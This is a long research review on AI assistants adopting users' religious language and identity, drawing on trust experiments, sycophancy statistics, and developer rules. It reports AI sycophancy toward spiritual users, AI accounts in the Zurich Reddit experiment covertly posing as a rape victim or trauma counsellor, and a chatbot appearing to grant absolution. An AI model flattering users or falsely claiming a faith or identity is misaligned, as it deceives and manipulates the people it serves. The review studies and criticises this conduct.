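Two experiments with secular messages found that readers thought less of an AI's words once they knew the source. In *Revealing the source*, a 2024 study of responses to emotional problems, participants first rated ChatGPT's responses as more authentic than human ones, but rated the human ones as more authentic when the sources were revealed. *The illusion of empathy* reports how ratings of supportive messages changed when participants learned who had supposedly written them.

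| Author revealed | Authenticity before | Authenticity after |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 3.78 | 2.08 |
| Unknown person | 3.80 | 2.15 |
| Friend | 3.83 | 4.35 |

The AI did almost exactly as badly as the human stranger. People seem to have marked down the messages because the author had no relationship with them, whether or not the author was human. An assistant that says "we believers" is trying to supply that relationship. If the phrase makes it seem less like a stranger, it could recover some of the lost authenticity. But if users see the claim as false, the assistant will still seem like a stranger and will also seem dishonest.

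Disclosing the use of AI does not always reduce trust. *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* reports an experiment in which one player received a message from another. Trust did not differ significantly whether the sender disclosed writing with AI, disclosed writing without it or disclosed nothing. A person still chose to send the message and could keep or break any promise in it. A Muslim adviser who uses AI to draft an email to a Muslim client may therefore lose little trust by admitting it.

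A machine that passes for a person may even have an advantage over real people. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) found that an AI operator won more trust than human operators did in a study of romance scams.

Someone using an assistant such as ChatGPT in the ordinary way knows from the start that it is an AI. The large falls in perceived authenticity occurred when participants discovered that a message they had liked came from a machine, so those experiments don't show how much a reminder such as "I am an AI" would reduce an ordinary user's trust. Disclosure matters more once a reply leaves the conversation. If a user copies a paragraph beginning "as Muslims, we should be careful about interest" into a family group chat, her relatives may take it for her own words or a scholar's.

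### Believers who like talking to a machine

*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) found that Americans who were more religious were also more open to moral advice from AI, so the robot preacher results may not reflect a general wariness of AI among religious people.

A religious setting may encourage people to accept a machine's recommendations. Duke Fuqua's *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI* describes experiments by Keisha Cutright and colleagues on choices such as financial products and dental treatments. In one, participants wrote about what God meant to them. In another, people in a dental clinic's waiting room heard either music that evoked God or secular music. Those who had been thinking about God were more willing to rely on AI recommendations.

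In these experiments, the reminder of God came from the task or the waiting room, and the AI didn't mention religion. But an assistant that opens with a blessing also brings God to mind. This could gain the trust even of a user who thinks the assistant's claim to be a believer is absurd, because the blessing would work without making it seem like part of her in-group. This explanation is speculative, and psychologists have often failed to reproduce the effects of subtle cues such as background music. If it is right, a Christian blessing might also work on a Muslim who believes in the same God, which the in-group explanation wouldn't predict.

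Some believers value an AI because it is outside their community. *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* (2026) reports that participants considered AI impartial and private, and liked getting guidance without risking their standing among people they knew. Someone who is beginning to doubt the resurrection, for example, may not want to tell another member of the congregation. An assistant that replied "we Christians all struggle with this" might comfort this person, or might spoil the sense of confiding in something outside the church.

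More worryingly, one participant in the same study said that the religious meaning of Daily Thankful, a system that observes the user's daily life, made the observation feel less intrusive. The system collects the same information whatever meaning its designers attach to it. Other participants were more suspicious. One feared that debating with an AI could place it between the user and God, and another feared that small shifts in its wording could lead to "cult-like influences".

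*Designing Around Stigma* (2026), an interview study of a chatbot for menstrual health, shows that religion can affect trust even if the chatbot never professes a faith. One user greeted it with "AOA", short for "as-salamu alaykum". Some users saw the chatbot as female, which mattered because Islamic norms limit contact between women and unrelated men. The researchers concluded that seeing it as female made users trust it more and feel more willing to ask intimate questions. An assistant can therefore fit a user's religious expectations by seeming female, and a test based only on scripture and greetings would miss this.

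Both studies are small and qualitative, so they can't show how common these reactions are. But their participants used or discussed a machine for a purpose they cared about, which is more realistic than guessing the colour of a watch.

### When mirroring would raise trust and when it would backfire

None of these experiments gave believers the same advice from the same assistant with and without a religious register. Basoah and colleagues varied the register but not religion, and Jackson and colleagues varied the speaker but kept the religious language. The experiments therefore leave it uncertain whether a religious register makes users trust an assistant more, or they hear it as an imitation and trust the assistant less.

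Better imitation would probably help, but it would solve only part of the problem. Queer participants complained that even people who use the slang don't use it constantly. Basoah and colleagues had GPT-4 produce the slang by imitating celebrities such as the drag performer RuPaul, and current models could write something more natural. A model could also learn that most Muslims don't put three Arabic blessings into a message about fees. But better writing would not remove the objection that the speaker isn't Black or isn't Muslim. Users who object on those grounds might find a more convincing imitation more offensive.

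Whether the user came for religious help probably matters more. One of Basoah's participants said that slang has "a time and a place", and a factual quiz was not the right setting for it. Somebody who asks for a prayer before surgery has already made religious language appropriate, so it is less likely to seem like a sales technique. She may also be frightened, and she has no easy way to check what the assistant tells her about God's will. Mirroring seems most likely to increase trust in these conversations. The same phrases would more often seem out of place in an answer about a tax return.

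The type of mirroring also matters. Returning a greeting implies very little about the assistant, but when it says "I'm a believer too", the user may wonder how software can believe anything. The sociolect and preacher experiments both suggest that people may resist a machine that takes on an identity or role they think belongs to humans. Sun and Wang's results suggest that people are less guarded when a machine quietly agrees with them. An open, false claim of faith may therefore be less persuasive than advice that an assistant has silently adjusted to fit assumptions about what Muslims think.

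Even a reliable finding of no average effect could hide a strong effect on some users. In Basoah's experiment, some queer participants felt mocked, while another wrote, "I enjoy being called diva!" If a religious register made one believer in five far too trusting and the other four slightly less trusting, the average effect could be zero. An experimenter has to use the same register with everyone in a group, but an assistant with a memory could learn which users like it and use it only with them.

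## Records of real use: spiritual advice, religious chatbots and covert accounts

Only records of ordinary conversations could show whether an assistant reserves religious language for users who like it, and the companies that hold those records mostly publish percentages. Those percentages cover sycophancy, false identities and the repetition of users' values, which overlap with religious mirroring but don't measure it.

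### Claude's answers to spiritual questions

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) started from a random sample of 1 million conversations on claude.ai in March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000, and in roughly 38,000 of these the user asked what they should do in their own life. The researchers left out requests for information and general opinions, so "Should I leave my church?" would count but "What does Paul say about divorce?" would not.

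Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded the conversations for sycophancy. It judged whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly regardless of what the user wanted to hear. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of all guidance conversations, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, the highest rate of the nine subjects.

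None of these criteria concerns religious language. Suppose a Catholic asks whether she should lend her savings to a man from her parish. A reply that blesses her, quotes Proverbs on debt and tells her to keep the money should pass. "As a fellow Catholic, I'd advise against it" should also pass, because the advice is sound even though the model falsely claims to be Catholic. A reply that praises her generosity and tells her to trust her instincts should fail, even if it never mentions religion. The rate of mirroring in the same conversations could therefore be much higher than 38%, or close to zero.

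The figure is still a good reason to look for mirroring in conversations about spirituality. A claim to share someone's faith probably does most harm when the advice that comes with it only repeats what they already wanted to do. Religious language and sycophancy may also occur together. In later research, Anthropic found that Claude's warm responses were often encouraging and positive as well, and blessings are warm. But the published figures don't show whether the sycophantic conversations about spirituality contained more blessings than the others.

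The grading standard is also harder to apply to religion than to most subjects. If a man writes that God has called him to the priesthood, it is unclear whether frankness requires Claude to question the call. If the grader treats such questioning as required, it will mark a respectful reply as sycophantic. Anthropic's researchers checked a small number of gradings by hand, using conversations that users had agreed to share, and they acknowledge that the grader may make mistakes. If it wrongly marked respectful replies about religious belief as sycophantic, the 38% would be too high, but the figure for career advice would be unaffected.

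Bharath (2026), in *Need spiritual guidance?*, reports that a woman from a family in Chennai lost her daughter in a car crash. A well-known guru told the mother that the death was the work of karma and an opportunity to connect with her inner nature. Her sister, Kripa Vaidyanathan, called this cruel, and the family turned to chatbots, partly because "ChatGPT is not judging you". The guru was willing to tell the mother what she didn't want to hear, but she needed comfort, and a grader may not always be able to tell comfort from flattery. However, Noreen Herzfeld, a professor at a Catholic seminary in Minnesota, told Bharath that chatbots are too eager to agree and that people who want to grow need a teacher who can challenge them.

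Anthropic aimed its new training at relationship advice because that subject had the most sycophantic conversations. It made up 12% of the guidance conversations, and a quarter of those, about 1,100, were sycophantic. Spirituality had a higher rate of sycophancy but fewer sycophantic conversations in total, so it can't have made up much more than 8% of the sample, or about 3,000 conversations.

The researchers found that Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back, compared with 9% of the rest. So they invented relationship problems in which the user criticises Claude's first assessment or gives a lot of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two answers to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against Claude's constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants it to behave.

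The researchers tested the next models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, on the openings of real conversations in which an older Claude had been sycophantic, presenting the earlier replies as the new model's own. This is a hard test because Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Both new models also improved across all the guidance subjects combined, but Anthropic gave no separate result for spirituality. Other parts of the training had changed too, so the relationship exercises may not account for all of the improvement. A model could also learn to disagree with a Catholic user and still claim to be Catholic.

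In 22% of cases, people mentioned another source of support, such as a relative or a professional. But the transcripts end when the conversation does, so Anthropic couldn't tell whether Claude had changed anyone's mind. They don't show, for example, whether someone whom Claude encouraged to leave a congregation did so.

### Repeating a user's values

An earlier study came closer to measuring mirroring, though of values rather than faith. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) started with 700,000 Claude conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for judgment as well as facts. Claude models then listed the values that the user and Claude had each expressed, such as "family bonds" or "professional growth", and classified how Claude had responded to the user's values.

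Claude was disproportionately likely to express values the user had just expressed. According to Anthropic's *Values in the wild*, a summary for general readers, it strongly supported the user's values in 28.2% of the conversations. It reframed them in 6.6%, acknowledging them while adding another perspective, and strongly resisted them in 3.0%. In the rest, its response was milder or neutral, or the user had expressed no values.

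According to a blog post by VIVE, which makes virtual-reality headsets, Claude repeated the user's values in about a fifth of the strongly supportive conversations. That would be between 5% and 6% of all the conversations in the study. The post's example of the wording is "I also value...", which goes some way towards claiming to share the user's faith. A Muslim who explains that modesty matters to her, and reads that Claude values modesty too, may feel that she is among friends, though she has learned nothing about modesty.

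Anthropic says that repeating a user's values is sometimes appropriate and sometimes "pure sycophancy", and that the results don't show which is which. Much of the repetition was probably harmless. Users stated authenticity more often than any other value, most often in conversations about marketing copy, fiction or career materials. For example, Claude is following instructions when it tries to make an advert sound authentic because a baker asked for that.

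The method would also have missed many religious users. To protect privacy, Huang and colleagues recorded a user's values only if the user stated them outright, and they found none in 55% of the conversations. A woman who mentions that she has just come home from Mass, for example, gives Claude a strong cue to her religious identity without stating any value.

There is also no similar count for human advisers, so it's hard to say whether Claude repeated people's values back to them unusually often. Priests, therapists and good friends do this all the time, sometimes as a deliberate technique.

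### Covert accounts on Reddit

The best record of AI claiming false identities comes from an experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to comments that change their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers had AI-run accounts join these discussions without telling anybody. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes the first results. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, and the researchers kept the 478 that were not later deleted.

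| Who wrote the comment | What the writer had to go on | Comments that earned a delta (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI, generic | The post | 17% (12–23%) |
| AI, personalised | The post and guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% (13–25%) |
| AI, trained on the forum's successful comments | The post and the community's style | 9% (5–14%) |
| Human users | Whatever they knew | 3% (2–3%) |

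Guesses about the poster's identity made almost no difference. They included politics and ethnicity but not religion, and there is no strong reason to expect religion to add much more. The AI trained to write like the community did about half as well as the generic one, which is evidence against the idea that sounding like people is a good way to persuade them. That evidence is modest because the community version used a single modified model, while the other two versions drew on three. The gap between AI and humans is probably overstated, since the researchers compared all human replies, including careless ones, with the winner of a knockout among 16 AI drafts.

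The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. CMV Mod Team (2025), in *META*, said the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quoted an account that wrote "as a Black man" to criticise Black Lives Matter. The university formally warned the lead researcher.

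A content analysis published in June 2026 measured how common such claims were in an archive of 1,532 comments from 33 accounts. It distinguished identity targeting, in which a comment refers to characteristics of the person it answers ("You're a nurse, so you know how tired the staff are"), from identity adoption, in which the account claims an identity for itself ("I'm a nurse myself").

The analysis found targeting in 707 comments (46%) and adoption in 657 (43%). At least one of them appeared in 1,030 comments (67%), so 334 must have contained both. Mirroring is most likely in those 334, but a comment could contain both without mirroring the poster, for example by mentioning the poster's politics while adopting the persona of a nurse.

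The published totals don't show how many comments involved religion. For targeting, they combine religion with race, gender, politics and several other categories. For adoption, the coding instructions listed demographic, professional and experiential identities but didn't name religion. A comment that began "as a Catholic" might have counted as demographic, but there is no figure for such comments. The one religious example that the CMV Mod Team listed was a hostile comment in which an account accused members of a religious group of causing hundreds of deaths.

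Llama 3.3 70B, the AI model that did the labelling, also applied the targeting label loosely. One comment received it for the remark that a poster's understanding of Abrahamic religions "seems oversimplified", and another for a mention of teenagers. Neither excerpt refers to the poster's identity. The 46% therefore probably overstates how often the accounts appealed to the identity of the person they were answering. The researchers checked 100 of the model's identity labels and found no systematic errors, though that result would depend on how strictly they read the definition.

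Many of the false identities served a purpose other than mirroring. The account that wrote as a Black man used an insider's authority to criticise a movement associated with Black people, and the claim would have worked at least as well on a white reader as on a Black one. A religious version would be an account that says "as a Muslim" to make an attack on Islam more believable to Christians. That would still be a membership claim, but the speaker would neither share the reader's faith nor pretend to.

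The accounts also show that a false identity can occur without sycophancy. The forum requires every direct reply to challenge the poster's view, and 93% of the comments contained some disagreement. Most of them would have passed a test for excessive agreement, even though the accounts included an invented trauma counsellor who argued with strangers about abuse.

The researchers instructed the models to persuade people and reviewed each comment before it was posted. The experiment is therefore much weaker evidence about an ordinary assistant that nobody has told to win an argument. It is better evidence about what a company or political campaign could do if it wanted accounts that pose as believers, since GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, which wrote most of the comments, evidently didn't refuse often enough to stop the experiment. The content analysis did not test whether comments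 that claimed an identity earned more deltas. A delta shows only that someone said their view had shifted, and nobody checked a month later whether the change had lasted.

### Chatbots that speak from within a faith

Other developers openly build and advertise chatbots with a religious voice. *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* (Ahmad, 2026) compares 17 products for Muslims. Governments back some of them, including a chatbot from the UAE Fatwa Council that answers common questions about religious law from a fixed set of authoritative texts. Ask AiDeen, from the popular commercial app Muslim Pro, cites the Qur'an and hadith (reports of what Muhammad said and did), but the model it runs on is undisclosed. Ansari Chat's code is public. Ahmad found no information about sources for IslamicGPT or Maarifa AI.

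SheikhGPT is the only product in Ahmad's comparison listed with a "virtual scholar persona", and it discloses very little about where its rulings come from. Most of the others offer to search, quote or explain texts. But Ahmad compared the products' features rather than their answers, so any of them might still write "we Muslims" when a user asks about fasting.

If an Islamic chatbot says "we", its developers have either decided which Muslims the word refers to or failed to decide. WisQu serves Shia users, while most of the other chatbots follow Sunni thought. Ahmad warns that a chatbot can blend the two legal traditions without telling the user, and can turn a long-standing disagreement among scholars into one confident answer. He also worries about personalisation, because a system that infers a user's beliefs may show her only the opinions she already holds.

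If every branch of a religion has its own chatbot, users can choose the one that sounds like them. The result may be much the same as mirroring, even though a chatbot with a fixed Shia voice, for example, doesn't mirror anyone. Ahmad expects separate chatbots to increase trust within each community and deepen the divisions between communities.

Some religious chatbots speak as the figure their users worship. Just Like Me, a company in Southern California, sells video calls with an AI-generated Jesus for $1.99 a minute, or $49.99 a month for 45 minutes. KSL's *From 'BuddhaBot' to $1.99 chats with AI Jesus* reports that the company trained its model on the King James Bible and on sermons by preachers it hasn't named, so callers can't find out whose theology they are paying for. When a reporter asked about AI and religion, the avatar compared AI to a lamp that lights a path "while we walk with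 God". The word "we" presents the avatar as a fellow believer, though it would presumably say the same thing to an atheist.

The avatar may adapt more over repeated calls, because it remembers earlier conversations. According to CKOM, Chris Breed, the chief executive, said of such avatars, "They're your friend. You've made an attachment." He seems to have meant this as a recommendation, but a company that charges by the minute earns more from attached callers, whether or not the advice is any good.

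GitaGPT has no such incentive. Vikas Sahu, a website builder near New Delhi, offers it free, and its avatars of the Hindu god Krishna give advice drawn from the Bhagavad Gita. Sahu says he receives hundreds of grateful messages. He told Bharath that he trusts the chatbot because it rests on the word of God, and asked, "How could Krishna steer anyone wrong?" But a language model selects the verse, applies it to a concern such as the user's marriage, and writes the reply. Liz Bucar, a religion professor at Northeastern University, objected that a sacred text needs a community to interpret it, and that feeding the text to a bot doesn't determine its answers.

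Sahu is probably sincere. If he can extend his trust in Krishna to the output of software he built, a user in distress can easily do the same. She would only have to believe that the chatbot's words come from a source she already reveres, even if she doesn't think of the chatbot as a fellow Hindu.

### A monk and a rabbi who don't exist

Religion News Service reported in August 2026 that Yang Mun, who appears on Instagram as an elderly Buddhist monk in a saffron robe, is AI-generated. The account has more than 2.5 million followers. Its videos cover forgiveness, anxiety and diet, and the Yang Mun website sells books and a healing programme. Saahera Ashraf, a 32-year-old in Toronto, had believed he was a real teacher and saved some of his posts.

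Nikki Mirghafori, a Buddhist teacher and AI scientist, looked through the account during an interview and couldn't find a disclosure that the monk was artificial. According to *AI Spiritual Advisors*, an article from the Christian ministry Amazing Facts, a careful viewer may notice an "AI Content" label. Both can be true, but a label that an AI scientist misses is unlikely to help other viewers much. Mirghafori then came across a video that prescribed coconut water, olive oil and lime juice for back pain, and said, "He's basically selling snake oil."

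The robe and wrinkles imitate signs of commitment that are credible because they normally require sacrifice. Viewers see an old man who appears to have given his life to a discipline, and nothing about a short video prompts them to wonder whether he exists. The robot preachers in Kyoto and Singapore lacked this advantage because their audiences could see they were robots.

"Rabbi Goldman", a character with the beard, black hat and coat of an Orthodox rabbi, gathered more than 1.5 million followers before Instagram removed the account. He promised to reveal what Jews know about money and directed viewers to a $9 guide called *How to Make and Invest Money Like the Jews*. Rabbi Mois Navon, an Orthodox rabbi and engineer in Israel, called the character "a deep fake for antisemitism". The pitch relied on a stereotype about Jews and made sense only to people who aren't Jewish, so Goldman was hardly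 mirroring his audience.

These accounts are very different from an assistant that picks up a user's own faith, but they show that a synthetic religious voice can attract a huge audience when people think it is human. They don't show how much that audience trusts it. A follower may be devout, curious, hostile or another automated account, and Religion News Service gives no sales figures for the books or the guide. We also can't tell how many followers the disguise attracted, because there is no matching monk clearly labelled as AI or matching health influencer without the robe for comparison.

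Other religious AIs identify themselves. Shaykh AI, which draws on the teachings of a Sufi teacher in Vancouver, calls itself a "compassionate Sufi guide" but adds that it is not a human or a spiritual authority. A university project in Texas trained a system on more than 1,000 hours of lectures by Swami Sarvapriyananda, a Hindu monk in New York. When he tested it, it could direct him to the point in a video where he had said something it attributed to him, so users can check such attributions themselves.

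In April 2024, the website Catholic Answers introduced Father Justin, an AI character that answered questions about the faith. Although the character was openly an AI, in at least one conversation the chatbot responded to a user's confession with what sounded like absolution, which in Catholic teaching only a priest can give. After criticism, Catholic Answers dropped the title "Father" and admitted that it hadn't expected anyone to ask a chatbot to forgive their sins. The user may have been joking, testing the software or serious, and the published account doesn't say whether they later went to a priest.

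## Surveys and rules: what believers want and what developers permit

Catholic Answers was criticized because its chatbot behaved too much like a priest. Researchers at Brigham Young (Latter-day Saint), Baylor (Baptist), Notre Dame (Catholic) and Yeshiva (Jewish) have the opposite complaint about general-purpose assistants. They say these assistants hardly mention religion, even when someone asks about grief or a failing marriage.

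*Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) describes the group's AllFaith benchmark, a set of 150 questions that don't mention religion but on which religions offer plenty of guidance, such as "How can I save my marriage from infidelity?" The researchers put each question once to 27 models and told them nothing about the user. Gemini 3.1 Pro then checked the answers for religious ideas, practices or leaders, and a single passing mention was enough for full marks. On average, only 8.4% of answers contained any such mention.

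The researchers also surveyed 1,125 American adults. For each of ten questions, respondents rated whether they would expect an answer to refer to religion, from "definitely not" to "definitely yes". Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* compared people and models by topic.

| Topic | How often people expected religion in the answer | How often models mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Grief and loss | 59% | 16% |
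| Family, parenting and forgiveness | 55% | 10% |
| Ethics, such as lying to friends | 45% | 5% |

David Wingate, who leads the research, made the best case for changing this in an interview with Sinai and Synapses, a project on religion and science. Assistants readily refer people to friends, family and books, but not to a pastor, rabbi or imam. A widow who belongs to a congregation already knows people who would bring her food and sit with her, and an assistant that never mentions them may leave out the most useful advice it could give her.

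### Expecting religion and wanting it

The gap is probably real, but these figures exaggerate it. The researchers began with 343 questions and kept the 150 on which people and models differed most. Each question had only 32 or 33 human ratings, so some questions probably made the list by chance. The models that searched real chat logs for questions were also told to keep only those where a good answer would probably be incomplete without religion or spirituality, which comes close to assuming what the benchmark is supposed to test.

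The survey told participants they would read "ethical, moral or religious questions" that might come up between two ordinary people, so it didn't ask what they want from an AI, either. Expecting an answer to mention God also isn't the same as wanting it to, since an atheist can expect the mention and be annoyed by it. Across all 343 questions, the average rating was about 3 out of 5, which meant "maybe". People who were more religious gave higher ratings.

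Some of the examples are also debatable. The researchers fault GPT-5.4 for giving the age of the universe as 13.8 billion years without mentioning creation narratives, which 65% of respondents supposedly expected in some form. Many believers would be content with the number. In another example, a user who has made many mistakes in the past year gets a list of practical steps and a suggestion to see a "therapist, counselor, spiritual advisor, or trusted mentor". The researchers present this answer as having no religious content, although by their own rule the mention of a spiritual advisor should arguably have earned it full marks.

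The weak correlation (0.257) between people's expectations that religion would be mentioned and models' mentions of it is better evidence, because it covers all 343 questions and doesn't depend on picking the worst cases. It suggests that models don't limit mentions of religion to the questions where people expect them.

Wingate and colleagues want a model to recognise when religion is relevant, without bringing it into every answer or assuming that the user wants it. The model could, for instance, mention religious resources as one option or ask whether the user would like that perspective. Asking also replaces a guess based on a name with the user's own answer. But the same offer would become tiresome at the end of every reply about a bad week.

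Wingate told Sinai and Synapses that if the assistant already knows a user is Jewish, it should give the Jewish perspective, and the question is then whether the answer was a good Jewish one. The assistant can do this without sounding Jewish. "You could talk to your rabbi" earns full marks on the benchmark, and so would "we Jews have always known how to mourn". The survey therefore supports telling users relevant things about religion, but it doesn't show that they want an assistant to adopt their greetings or claim their faith.

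### Who asks a chatbot for moral advice

Mirroring a user's religious identity matters more because believers take moral questions to chatbots. In two American surveys in 2025, of 348 and 347 people, Zheng and colleagues found that those who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often (correlations of 0.31 and 0.33).

The researchers also asked whether chatbots are "trusted authorities" for moral advice. In both surveys, more observant people agreed more, by 0.21 and 0.16 points on a seven-point scale for each extra point of religious practice. After the researchers adjusted for age, education, income, social status and politics, the first figure barely changed, but the second fell to 0.07 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Religious Americans fairly clearly consult chatbots more, but the evidence that they also see chatbots as greater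 moral authorities is weaker.

The main explanation seems to be that religious people tend to seek moral advice from many sources. In the mediation models, a habit of seeking it from non-religious human and other sources accounted for about 72% of the association in the first survey and 45% in the second. Perceived authority accounted for a little over a fifth in each. This is mildly reassuring, since someone who also asks her sister and her doctor can compare their opinions with the chatbot's.

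Even a slight gain in trust from "we believers" could still matter, because the users an assistant would address in religious language are disproportionately those who bring it moral questions, and some may already regard it as an authority. In the second survey, the only one to measure this, more observant people also saw chatbots as somewhat more humanlike, even after adjustments. They might therefore find a machine's profession of faith a little less absurd than other users would, though nobody tested this.

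The surveys measured how often people seek advice, not whether they follow it, and they can't show that religion causes the habit. Each sample had only four people who identified as Muslim, so the results mostly describe American Christians and the non-religious. AI can influence people even when they haven't accepted any advice. Zheng and colleagues cite an experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues in which an AI writing assistant shifted people's views on social issues by suggesting slanted ways to finish their sentences.

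### Adaptation as respect

One argument for adapting to a user's faith is that an answer that ignores it can be wrong as well as cold. For *Is AI really neutral about religion?*, Brown (2026) spoke to Raza Merchant, who built the chatbot hyder.ai for Shia Muslims. Merchant said that general-purpose models had enough information about Islam but often lacked the context to answer a Shia accurately. For example, many Shia combine some of the five daily prayers, so a timetable that treats five separate prayer times as the rule for all Muslims would mislead them.

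Tone matters too. If a woman who prays every day asks how to cope with a death and reads that "some people find comfort in prayer", the assistant is talking about her as an anthropologist might. Wingate doesn't accept that a secular voice is neutral, and it is hard to see why it would be. People don't call it mirroring when an assistant gives an atheist secular advice in secular language, even though it sounds like him.

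Some of the sharpest objections come from believers. Dennis Petri, who directs the International Institute for Religious Freedom, turned down an invitation to help train a conservative chatbot. He argues in Christian Daily International's *The danger of trusting a chatbot with the right opinions* that a worldview someone can install with a line of instructions is only "a costume". He makes the same complaint about a chatbot from the faith-technology company Gloo, which he says adjusts its spiritual answers to what users already believe. "If I want something that agrees with me, I already own a mirror", he writes. He says he needs something that helps him find out when he is wrong, which Christians used to call discipleship.

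Wingate has a similar worry about sycophancy. Religion teaches people to repent, give more and make sacrifices, but he says AI often gives them the answers they want to hear. An assistant that respected a Christian's faith would therefore sometimes have to say unwelcome things based on that faith.

Petri's argument is a stronger objection to adapting conclusions to the user than to adapting vocabulary. A confessor speaks the penitent's language and still assigns a penance. But a company that measures customer satisfaction may find it easier to adopt a user's religious language than to tell the user something unwelcome.

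### The case for neutral advice

The assistant could instead give everyone the same advice in the same plain voice, unless they ask for something else. It then wouldn't have to guess what a Methodist thinks or clumsily imitate a small faith it knows little about. Neutral advice is also easier to check, because if a Muslim and a Catholic compare their answers about the same fund, any difference should have a reason both can understand.

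Consistency is a weaker kind of neutrality. Israelsen and colleagues consider it defensible for a model to challenge every proposed change of religion, or to affirm every one, as long as it treats all faiths alike. They found uneven treatment but avoid the word "bias". Wingate, who did not co-write the paper, told Sinai and Synapses that the unevenness was bias and that the right amount of it was zero.

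Neutrality is difficult because someone has to decide what it sounds like. Christopher Helland, a sociologist of religion, told Brown that "there is no neutral activity online when it comes to AI". Helland also expects an assistant's influence to grow as people use it repeatedly and come to trust it, even if it never claims religious authority. An impersonal voice might make the assistant's assumptions harder to notice.

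Neutrality works well for the 1.8% fee on the Muslim saver's fund, which is high whatever she believes. It works badly for the bonds, because a strictly uniform answer would either leave out *riba* or explain it to every customer, including those who aren't Muslim.

A more radical view is that believers shouldn't take such questions to AI at all. The Wild Hunt's *Study Finds AI Often Omits Religious Perspectives in Ethical Questions* (2026), from a Pagan news site, raises this possibility in its headline. The interview with Wingate also considers whether religious leaders should tell people to have these conversations offline. Zheng and colleagues note that Pope Leo XIV has warned against relying on AI as an oracle, though religious Americans evidently still consult it. Wingate doesn't ask AI life questions himself, but admits this may be "a luxury belief" for someone with a family and a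 supportive church. Lonely people may have nobody else to ask late at night.

### Adaptation without membership

A third view, between these two, is that an assistant may know a user's faith, reason within it and use its vocabulary, but must not claim to belong to it. A Hindu accountant who specialises in Islamic mortgages can greet clients with "salaam" and discuss *riba* without deceiving anyone, but he would be deceiving them if he said "we Muslims".

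Users lose very little under this rule, since the advice is the same without the "we". The rule also leaves claims of membership to people who can truthfully make them. Open Forum reports that the SGPC, a body that manages Sikh shrines, issued a directive about a religious chatbot. A spokesperson for the makers replied, "As Sikhs ourselves, we understood that this area requires great care", and said they had never intended to disobey any Sikh directive. A Sikh institution can hold people to a statement like that, but can't do much about a chatbot that says the same thing on its own behalf.

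The rule has two gaps, however. An assistant can imply membership without stating it. After a month of "sister", "alhamdulillah" and "may our fasts be accepted", a user could reasonably conclude that the assistant at least regarded itself as Muslim. The rule also doesn't cover the reply that assumed the saver wanted nothing to do with conventional banks, since that reply guessed her faith without claiming one itself.

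### "Are you a believer too?"

If the saver asks this before deciding whether to follow the advice, careful versions of all three views lead to roughly the same reply, that the assistant is an AI and doesn't practise a religion. None of the religious critics or researchers above argues that it should say yes, and respect for someone's faith is a poor reason to lie to them.

The three views differ on what the assistant should say next. A strictly neutral assistant could stop there, but a bare "no" might suggest that it had considered Islam and rejected it, which is as misleading as "yes". She may also want to know whether the advice takes her religion seriously or whether the assistant will judge her for caring about interest. In a better reply, the assistant would say that it has taken the prohibition on *riba* into account, explain where scholars disagree, and suggest somebody qualified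 to ask.

Most users will never ask, so the question is too easy a test. A harder test is whether users would still trust the assistant if they learned how it won their trust. The philosopher Annette Baier proposed a similar test for trust between people in her 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust*.

The warning about bonds passes easily, because "I mentioned interest because you told me you were Muslim" gives the saver no reason to trust it less. Returning a greeting she used first also passes. A greeting prompted by her surname, or by something she said about Ramadan six months ago, is more doubtful, and she might well find it creepy. The profession of faith fails because it works only if she doesn't know that the same model would profess something else to a Catholic. The guess about banks also fails, because the advice would lose its credibility if the model added, "I told you to avoid them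 because I assumed Muslims like you would want to hear that."

So the test catches the silent guess that a ban on membership claims misses. But some people will forgive anything once they are attached to an assistant, and others will lose trust on learning something harmless, as readers of supportive messages did when they learned that an AI had written them. The test is therefore better used to judge whether she would still have good reasons to rely on the advice than to predict how she would feel.

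### What the developers' rules say

Anthropic uses a version of the same test. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. It also rules out even white lies and counts a false impression created through technically true statements as deception. A sincere "I'm a believer too" would plainly break these rules, and a month of blessings that imply a shared faith might break them too.

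The constitution addresses religion in one place, as an example. Explaining what a teaching means to its believers doesn't count as endorsing it, because the framework is clear from context. Claude can therefore tell a Catholic what absolution does without adding "according to Catholics" to every sentence.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that criticises both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". A model may help users think about what they would want on reflection, but it shouldn't treat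 its prediction "as a decision the user has already made", which is almost exactly the mistake about conventional banks.

The guidance on context is less helpful. According to Mowshowitz, under the new Spec the model should use what it knows about a user without overgeneralising, and work the information in silently or naturally where possible. This is sensible for a vegetarian who wants dinner ideas, but with religion, silence makes a wrong guess hard to catch. For example, an assistant might leave ordinary index funds off a Muslim user's list without saying so. A short note such as "I've left out funds that hold bonds" would solve most of the problem.

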